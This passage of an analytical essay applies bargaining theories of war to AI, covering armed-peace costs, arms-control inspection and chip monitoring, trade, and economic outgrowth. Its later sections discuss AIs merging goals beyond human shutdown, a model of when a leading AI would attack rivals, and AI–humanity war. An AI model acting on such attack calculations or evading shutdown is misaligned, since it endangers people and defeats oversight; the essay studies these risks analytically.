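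States may also bargain over things that are themselves sources of power, such as the Golan Heights before the 1967 war. In an earlier model of Fearon's, a state hands over such territory piece by piece without fighting, as long as each small concession weakens it only slightly. Powell adds that bargaining can break down where a single concession shifts power suddenly, as giving up a mountain pass might. A country's largest data centres could be a modern equivalent. A government might refuse to part with them, even for a good price, if it could not then resist the next demand.

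Rulers may choose a war that their country as a whole would rather avoid. Suppose the group in power keeps 80 per cent of the country's income while it rules and gets 20 per cent if it loses office. Its chance of staying in office is 50 per cent in peacetime and 90 per cent after a victory. If the country has an 80 per cent chance of winning a war that would destroy a tenth of the prize, it should accept any peaceful settlement that gives it more than 72 per cent of the prize. The rulers would turn down even the whole prize, because they expect to get 53 per cent of it for themselves from war and 50 per cent from peace.

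Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object in *The Armed Peace* that this kind of theory does not specify how fighting solves the commitment problem. A limited war may not stop the rising state from growing stronger. Complete conquest solves the commitment problem because the loser no longer has a government that could break a promise. But if occupation is expensive, the conqueror may have to withdraw and let the country rearm. Automation could therefore make conquest a cheaper and more lasting remedy for the fear of a rising rival.

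### Paying for deterrence every year

Conquest can also be tempting when power is not shifting. Most models of war include the cost of fighting but leave out the cost of the armies that keep the peace. States pay for these armies every year, and this armed peace, in which both sides keep spending on their militaries, may cost more in the long run than one decisive war.

President Eisenhower considered this possibility in 1953, when he wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the United States might have to stay ready indefinitely to do the Soviet Union more damage than the Soviets could do in return. He feared that the expense would "either drive us to war" or lead to some form of dictatorship, and that the government might have to consider starting a war at the best moment. Powell points out that Eisenhower apparently believed deterrence would work but worried about paying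 for it.

In Powell's model, at least one of two patient states prefers war if fighting would permanently destroy a smaller share of their combined resources than they spend on arms each year. If they spend 10 per cent and a war would destroy 8 per cent, peace is in danger even when attacking first brings no advantage. When attacking first does bring an advantage, a more destructive war can be worth starting.

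Eisenhower's fear did not come true. American defence spending fell from about 14 per cent of output in 1953 to about 5 per cent in 1990, and the Soviet Union broke up the following year without a war between the superpowers. A government that assumes its current military spending is permanent may therefore go to war to avoid spending that would have fallen anyway.

In *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, Fearon (2018) explains why military spending can grow. In his model, two states repeatedly choose how much to arm and whether to attack. Arms deter attacks and also help a state get its way in other disputes. Both states would gain by limiting their arms, but a state that disarms too far invites an attack. Fearon calls this limit the war constraint.

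Arming to deter an opponent makes peace less valuable to a state because it leaves the state less to consume. The state then gains more from a war that would end the expense, so its opponent needs more arms to deter it, which makes peace less valuable to the opponent too. Fearon's states can fall into this spiral even without doubts about each other's aims. This differs from the familiar security dilemma, in which such doubts lead states to arm even though they want only to keep what they have.

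Cheaper occupation would probably make this spiral worse. If victory became more valuable, each side would need more arms to deter the other. Automation could then raise the cost of armed peace while lowering the cost of conquest.

### Three wars that may have been cheaper than peace

Coe (2012) argues in *Economic Origins of War and Peace* that this mechanism has caused wars. His main case is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States contained Iraq with sanctions, inspections, no-fly zones and troops stationed nearby. Containment kept Saddam Hussein weak, but it became a heavier burden over time. Iraqis grew poorer, and foreign governments blamed the sanctions. Iraq also used its oil contracts to win over France, Russia and China, and its neighbours smuggled more goods. Iraq's army decayed while America's improved, so an invasion looked easier every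 year.

Two studies based on prewar information give a rough idea of the costs. William Nordhaus estimated that a war would cost $100 billion to $2 trillion. Steven Davis, Kevin Murphy and Robert Topel estimated $100 billion to $870 billion for war and $300 billion to $700 billion for continued containment. The ranges for war and containment overlap so much that an official could have defended either choice. They also leave out diplomatic and political costs, which Coe considers important but does not try to measure.

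Coe's account explains some things that fear of Iraqi weapons alone does not. The United States had better evidence of hidden weapons programmes in the early 1990s, when it did not invade, than in 2003, when it did. Inspectors could also have settled much of the uncertainty in 2003 by looking for laboratories and weapons. Coe concludes that Washington had already decided to stop paying for containment, and that the attacks of 11 September 2001 made the public willing to support war.

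The model fits Saddam less well. In the model, containment leaves him no better off than he would expect to be at war, yet he let the inspectors back in once an invasion looked likely. Washington also badly misjudged how war would compare with containment, largely because it was wrong about the cost of the occupation. American forces took Baghdad in about three weeks, but the occupation lasted more than eight years. By 2014, American spending on the war was near or above the highest estimate for containment, and more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians had died violently.

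Coe's second case concerns the revolts and coup attempts inside Iraq between the 1991 and 2003 wars. He counts eight serious attempts to remove Saddam, all of which failed. Sanctions imposed losses on Iraqis while they lived peacefully under Saddam, and a successful revolt might have ended the sanctions. Outsiders can therefore push two sides towards war by imposing losses on them while they remain at peace.

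Coe's third case, the American War of Independence, bears on whether tribute can replace conquest. After Britain defeated France in the Seven Years' War, it began to tax its American colonies, and the colonists expected the taxes to grow. Many of them already smuggled goods or moved to the frontier, where officials could hardly reach them. Heavy taxes would have driven more of them to do the same and slowed the settlement of the interior, where most of the colonies' future wealth lay. Coe argues that this lost growth would have been a greater loss than a war, which could destroy only what the colonists had already built. He doesn't estimate the lost growth, so the case is only suggestive.

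Tribute can therefore reduce the output it is meant to divide. In the earlier example, a yearly tribute of 25 left both sides better off than conquest, but only because the victim kept producing 100. A fixed payment might preserve the incentive to produce, if people trusted the stronger state not to demand more as they grew richer. A conqueror that ran its own machines on the captured land would not depend on that incentive.

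### When conquest beats armed peace

A simple calculation brings these costs together. Suppose two sides share a prize worth 1 a year. Armed peace costs them *a* a year between them. A war costs *w* once, and the winner then pays an occupation cost of *o* a year. The discount factor *d* is the value today of a payment of 1 next year. Conquest leaves more to divide if

(a − o)/(1 − d) > w

The left-hand side is the total value today of everything saved by replacing armed peace with an occupation. With *d* at 0.95, a yearly payment of 1 is worth 20 in total. With *w* at 0.8, the options compare as follows:

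| | Yearly cost | Cost of war | Total left to divide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed peace | 0.10 | 0 | 18.0 |
| Conquest, expensive occupation | 0.12 | 0.8 | 16.8 |
| Conquest, cheap occupation | 0.02 | 0.8 | 18.8 |
| Verified arms agreement | 0.01 | 0 | 19.8 |

Armed peace is the better choice when occupation is expensive, but when occupation is cheap, conquest leaves 18.8 to divide, compared with 18 under armed peace. If each side has an even chance of winning, each expects 9.4 from war, and no division of the 18 can give both of them that much. Bargaining then fails even though neither side is hiding anything and the balance of power is not shifting.

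"More to divide" refers to what the two sides expect before the war. Afterwards the winner has all 18.8 and the loser has nothing. Coe infers from his theory that some wars improve welfare and that outsiders may do harm by stopping them. That inference is dangerous where the winner does not need the losers, because the sum measures wealth and does not include whether the losers survive.

The result also depends on an unusually heavy arms burden. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put the world's military spending in 2024 at about 2.5 per cent of output. If *a* were 0.025, cheap conquest would save a total of 0.1, far less than the 0.8 the war would cost. With *a* at 0.10, a war costing more than two years' worth of the prize would not pay even if occupation were free, so the risk of nuclear retaliation could easily outweigh the savings. With greater impatience (*d* at 0.90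 instead of 0.95), cheap conquest would only break even.

The case for conquest is weaker still when there are several powers, because a state that beats one rival must still arm against the rest. If half of the 0.10 went on forces facing other states, conquest would save 0.05 a year and cost 0.02 a year to maintain. The net saving of 0.03 a year would be worth 0.6 in total, less than the cost of the war. The remaining powers might also arm more heavily after seeing a neighbour conquered. The case for conquest is strongest when only two powers are left.

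A verified agreement leaves both sides more to divide than any other option in the table, and it doesn't have to be perfect. If occupation costs 0.02, peace leaves more than conquest as long as arms and inspections together cost less than 0.06 a year. A merger by consent could save money in the same way if somebody could enforce its terms.

### Agreements that each side can check

In Coe's model of Iraq, the United States would have needed neither containment nor war if it could have detected any nuclear weapons work instantly and at no cost. It could have threatened to respond at once, so Iraq would have gained nothing by starting. In practice, Iraq had come close to a bomb before 1991 without inspectors noticing, and they learned of major parts of its weapons programmes only when the official in charge defected.

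The model also gives a test of whether a deal will hold. A state cheats if

λ × G > (1 − λ) × s × L

Here λ is the chance that cheating succeeds before anyone can react, *G* is the gain from success, *s* is the chance that others detect a failed attempt and *L* is the loss from being caught. Suppose *G* is 10 and *L* is 5. If cheating has a 5 per cent chance of succeeding in time, inspectors need to catch about 11 per cent of failed attempts to deter it. If it has a 20 per cent chance, they need to catch half. If the chance is above one in three, even catching every failed attempt is not enough. Rapid AI progress could break an agreement this way, because a cheater might gain a decisive advantage before inspectors reported anything.

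Inspection has worked best on large objects that are hard to move. The New START treaty let the United States and Russia each inspect the other's nuclear forces up to 18 times a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 during the pandemic, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. AI is harder to inspect than missiles because a state can copy a model onto hidden computers, and a factory that makes delivery robots may be able to make armed ones.

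Inspectors can also learn too much. Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that monitoring thorough enough to prove compliance often exposes a state to attack. A government that let a rival inspect its data centres and military software might reveal what to bomb or hack. AI could ease this problem if both sides trusted a program to check the secret data and report only whether anyone had broken the rules.

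Monitoring computer chips is a more specific proposal. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit suggests that specialised chips should occasionally save a copy of the model they are training. Inspectors could check the developer's records by comparing them with these copies and rerunning parts of the training. They would also have to track who owns the chips. Some of the technology exists. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software that could show which country its chips were in. But a chip's location does not reveal what it is computing, and no arms-control treaty yet requires this kind of monitoring. Better algorithms could also let a cheater train a dangerous model on fewer chips than inspectors were looking for.

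AI systems might one day make promises that others can check directly. Moshe Tennenholtz showed in *Program Equilibrium* (2004) that two programs able to read each other's code can cooperate where people could not trust each other. Each program cooperates only if the other's code is identical to its own, so neither can gain by cheating. This works for short programs, but nobody can yet read a large model's weights and prove what it will do in every situation, and its owner could replace it after the inspection. A workable promise would need secure hardware that shows which model is running and stops the owner from changing it.

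The main proposals of late 2026 fall well short of this. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, The Next Web, November 2026). The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They could slow shifts in power, which would help with the problem Powell describes, but they would not reduce the number of weapons states already pay for.

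They would also need a reliable measure of ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) with the company's own figures and an offer to collaborate. But Kaplan warned that perplexity misses much of models' capabilities and is easy to game. Using it would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful behaviour. If a company could make its models more powerful while their measured ability stayed under the limit, inspectors would be unlikely to catch it.

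Governments have promised even less. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). Neither the United States nor China signed.

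## Buying, merging or growing alone instead of conquering

A strong AI power could get much of what it wants without conquering anyone, even if no arms agreement held. It could buy goods or land, merge with its rivals, or grow until they hardly mattered.

### What conquest would save a buyer

An importer usually pays more for a product than it costs to make, and a conqueror could keep the difference. Suppose a country imports a billion barrels of oil a year at 70 dollars each, and each barrel costs 10 dollars to produce. Seizing the oil fields could save it 60 billion dollars a year, before the costs of war, occupation, sanctions and lost trade.

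Seizing goods instead of buying them saves much less when many firms compete to sell them, because competition pushes the price towards the production cost. The temptation to seize is therefore greatest for scarce resources. A leading AI power might also be able to pay for imports unusually cheaply, by selling AI services that cost it little beyond computers and electricity to provide.

States can also buy territory. In 1917 the United States bought the Danish West Indies for 25 million dollars in gold. But an owner can refuse to sell, as Denmark has with Greenland, and a buyer strong enough to invade may not accept the refusal.

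War also disrupts trade unrelated to the territory being fought over. *Trade in the shadow of war* (Thoenig 2024) reports estimates that war cuts trade between warring countries by 85 per cent and their trade with neutral countries by 12 per cent. Lost trade raised the cost of the Second World War to the countries that fought it by about a third.

### If automation makes countries self-sufficient

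*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which trade stops restraining states. Robots take over mining, manufacturing and farming, and cheap solar power replaces imported fuel. Countries need each other less, and each expects the others to treat it as expendable, so they arm. Governments then program drone fleets to strike back automatically when a rival crosses a set line, and a small violation starts a chain of counterattacks that kills almost everyone. The paper presents this as a possibility to avoid, not a forecast.

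Trade is only part of what makes war expensive, however. In Thoenig's model, two countries always settle a dispute peacefully if their costs of war add up to at least 16.3 per cent of consumption. Below that, the chance of peace is

(sum of the two costs / 16.3)²

With the trade of 2018, a major war would cost China 7.9 per cent of its consumption and the United States 10 per cent, which is enough to guarantee peace. Thoenig did not model full self-sufficiency, but his formula gives these results:

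| Trade between China and the United States | Sum of the two costs | Chance that a dispute leads to war |
|---|---|---|
| As in 2018 | 17.9% | 0% |
| Each buys from other countries what it bought from the other | 13.5% | 31% |
| Neither imports anything | 16% | 4% |

Self-sufficiency makes war only slightly more likely, because the model assumes that fighting would reduce each side's productivity by 8 per cent anyway. Switching to suppliers in neutral countries raises the risk more, because those imports would soften the loss. Studies of conflicts since 1950 also find that trade between two countries tends to make conflict between them less likely, while their trade with other countries tends to make it more likely.

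The percentages are not forecasts, because the model leaves out nuclear weapons and Thoenig assumed that leaders consider only the economic cost of war. For 2018, the same calculation put the chance of Russia and Ukraine settling a dispute peacefully at 94 per cent.

The cost of arming affects whether trade can keep two countries at peace. *Trade Interdependence, Arming and the Choice between War and Peace* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2025) models two countries that arm and then either fight over a resource or divide it and trade. War ends the trade but saves the winner the cost of arming later. If war is destructive enough, peace lasts even without much trade. If war is only moderately destructive, peace lasts when the countries make sufficiently different goods and so gain a lot from trade. When their goods are too similar, peace may last only between countries of unequal size, because evenly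 matched countries spend more on arms and would save more by fighting once. Two fully automated economies might make much the same goods, so trade could give evenly matched AI powers little protection from war.

### Comparative advantage and its limits

A common argument for peace is that a strong economy always gains from trading with a weak one, because of comparative advantage. A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less of other goods to make it than its trading partner does. Suppose a robot can make 20 tools or 10 baskets of food in an hour, while a farmer can make 1 tool or 2 baskets. The robot is better at both, but its owner gives up 2 tools for each basket it makes, while the farmer gives up only half a tool. If they trade 1 tool for 1 basket, the owner gets a basket for 1 tool instead of 2, and the farmer gets a tool for 1 basket instead of 2.

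This does not make the farmer's work worth more than the land and energy she uses. Suppose she grows 16 baskets a day, eats 6 and sells him 10, which saves him 10 tools. If her land, water and energy could run the robot for another two hours a day, it could grow 20 baskets or make 40 tools. If he took her land, water and energy, he would gain 40 tools a day but lose the 10 he saved through trade, leaving him 30 ahead.

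He could also lease them from her for 25 tools a day. He would still be 5 tools a day better off than when he bought her food, and she would have 13 tools left after buying her 6 baskets for 12, instead of the 10 she used to get. Seizing the land would save him those 25 tools a day, so leasing is better for him only if seizing and holding it would cost more than that. Automated policing could lower the cost of holding it.

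The farmer does well from the lease because she owns the land. If she rented it, the robot's owner could outbid her. Barnett (2025) argues in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that wages can be too low to buy food even when comparative advantage holds, especially once innovation slows while land and energy stay scarce. Barnett puts the chance of this at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100, but adds that people could still live well on dividends, welfare or charity.

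*On comparative advantage and AGI* compares people with horses, whose numbers fell sharply after the car was invented. *What about the horses* argues, more hopefully, that AGI would not make human labour worthless. It reports, however, that some critics accept this and still expect human labour to be worth less than the cost of subsistence. For a weak country, as for the farmer, secure ownership may matter more than having something to sell.

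### Growing alone

A leader might also ignore its rivals and outgrow them. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers whether an economy with AGI could grow faster as it got bigger, because it could turn output into more AI workers and robots, which would then produce more output. It illustrates the idea with the formula

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

where Y₀ is output at the start, t is the number of years and k sets the speed. As an example, let the leader start with 60 per cent of world output and grow by 5 per cent a year at first, which makes k equal to 1/1,200:

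| Year | Leader's output | Everyone else's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 15 | 240 | 80 | 75% |
| 19 | 1,200 | 109 | 92% |

The formula makes the leader's output infinite in year 20, so it must fail before then. It also treats the two economies as separate. If the leader had less than half of world output, the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it instead. The United States has about a quarter. Forethought thinks leading in AI could raise this to about 70 per cent if the United States repeated Britain's rise during the industrial revolution. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

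Rivals can also copy the leader's technology, which is the objection Forethought takes most seriously. For example, American AI companies would want to sell their services to German manufacturers. The AI would show German workers how to build better robots, and many of those robots would stay in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to stop its own companies from making profitable sales.

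A country could also grow by using resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured much of the rest could build an economy far larger than any on Earth. This assumes that nobody else has claimed these resources, that the leading country can use them and that its rivals do not stop it by force. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states from claiming territory in space, although American law lets companies own what they extract there. Forethought leaves open whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could seize over 90 per cent of the solar system's resources or only about 60 per cent, but even the smaller share could make a temporary lead permanent.

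Growing alone takes nothing that rivals own, but it may still frighten them into war. In the example, the leader's share rises by 17 percentage points between years 15 and 19. If its military power rose similarly, its rivals might attack before they fell too far behind. The leader would have less and less economic reason to attack, because by year 19 conquering everyone else would increase its output by at most 9 per cent.

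### Merging goals

AI systems might be able to merge in a way that countries can't. In *trade or merge?*, a mailing list message, Dai (2008) compares two AIs to two companies that want to cooperate. Companies that trade have to bargain, enforce contracts and work with incomplete information. Companies that merge avoid some of these problems, but then have to make sure managers and employees act in the owners' interests. Two AIs could build a third, give it a weighted average of their goals and hand over everything they own. They would only have to check the new AI while building it, which Dai thinks is much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. Dai infers that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton.

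The weights would presumably depend on each side's strength. For example, if A has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, its goals might get a weight of 0.6 and B's 0.4, and both would avoid the losses from fighting.

Weighting goals is not the same as dividing resources, however. If A and B each want as much as possible, an AI that maximises

0.6 × A's share + 0.4 × B's share

will give everything to A, because each unit counts for more there. They could agree on a fixed division of resources instead. The weights would also work if each additional unit mattered less than the one before. If satisfaction rises with the logarithm of each share, for instance, the same weights produce a 60–40 split.

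Different beliefs also complicate a merger. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) proves that when the parties disagree about the world, a fixed weighting is not generally Pareto-optimal, so another policy could look better to at least one of them without looking worse to the other. An optimal policy gives more weight over time to whoever predicts better. Suppose A and B start with equal weights, and A gives some event an 80 per cent chance while B gives it 40. If it happens, A's weight rises to two-thirds. Both accept this beforehand because each expects to be right. A party whose weight kept falling might want to leave, so the merged AI would need control of the assets by then.

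A more basic objection is that each side must reveal its strength before they can agree on weights, and could lose a secret advantage by doing so. They could let a neutral program check A's claim to such an advantage, with B promising a larger share if the claim is true. But B might have to reveal its own code for A to trust that promise, leaving both exposed before they had a deal. Either side might also build weapons just to demand a larger weight.

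Current AI models are poor candidates for such a merger because nobody can read a complete list of goals out of a neural network, let alone average two such lists. Any agreement would also face the enforcement problems described earlier.

*Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* points out that merging could endanger people even if it works. An AI that people can shut down may be unable to merge with one they can't. If merging brings a large advantage, AIs under human control could lose out. The economist Robin Hanson had hoped that AIs would use the same laws among themselves as with people, which would protect people's property. But AIs that kept the peace by merging would not need those laws.

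### When an AI would attack or agree

An AI with peaceful alternatives still has to compare them with an attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein extend their timing model to let the leading AI make this comparison. It attacks if

p × V + (1 − p) × L > N

where p is its chance of success, V the value of victory, L the value of its position after a failed attack and N the value of not attacking. If V is 100, N is 60 and L is 40, it attacks when its chance of success is above one in three. If a failed attack would also end its trade with the surviving AIs and reduce L to zero, it needs a chance above 60 per cent. A merger offer that raised N to 80 would increase this to 80 per cent.

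Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect the leading AI to attack in most cases unless failure carries a substantial penalty. More rivals would make an attack less attractive. An attacker with a 90 per cent chance of beating each of five rivals has only a 59 per cent chance of beating them all, if the outcomes are independent. An AI that does not know whether it is ahead also has more reason to defend itself, because a rival may be about to attack.

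In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein considers AI systems that are about as powerful as humanity and have goals that conflict with ours. He worries about poor information and sudden shifts in power, and also that the two sides would have trouble limiting a war once it began. Human enemies can use focal points, which are obvious lines, such as a coast or the ban on gas, that each side expects the other to respect. It makes sense to spare an enemy's cities partly because the enemy has reason to spare yours. But AIs may have no cities or civilians, and their data centres may be inside human cities.

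In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total war. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Holding back is therefore worthwhile only if a side thinks the other is at least 50 per cent likely to do the same. He suggests creating artificial focal points, for example by giving AIs their own territory or publishing a list that matches each human city with a computing cluster.

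Goldstein would also give AIs property and contract rights, so that both sides had more to lose from war. These rights help prevent war only while people have something that AIs would rather buy than take. He limits his analysis to roughly equal powers, since the stronger side loses less from conflict as the gap widens.

### States, factions and AI systems

States can trade, buy land and make treaties, but to grow alone, a government would have to hold back its own companies. States cannot average their goals as two AIs might, but they could build a shared AI that serves them all. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) suggests that states or companies would be more likely to build such an AI together, instead of racing each other, if they could bargain more easily over what it should do. States that could not agree on its goals might prefer separate systems.

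A faction that had seized a government could more easily stop technology from spreading than an elected government could, because it could have obedient AI run the state and could ignore lost profits. A company trying to outgrow the world would have to grow extraordinarily fast. Forethought imagines one that starts with $1 trillion of physical capital, such as machines, and doubles it every month. After nine months it would have $512 trillion, more than the roughly $400 trillion that the rest of the world owns. With one doubling a year, which Forethought considers more realistic soon after AGI, overtaking the rest of the world would take almost nine years even if no one else grew, so the company's government would have plenty of time to intervene. In another of Critch and Tsimerman's scenarios, self-sufficient robotics companies fear such intervention and end up at war with their governments.

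Merging might suit an AI system acting for itself better than it suits people. But the law does not let such a system own land or enforce a contract, so it can trade only through people or companies, who could keep the proceeds. Property rights would give it a lawful way to get resources, but they would also help an AI that later decided to fight.
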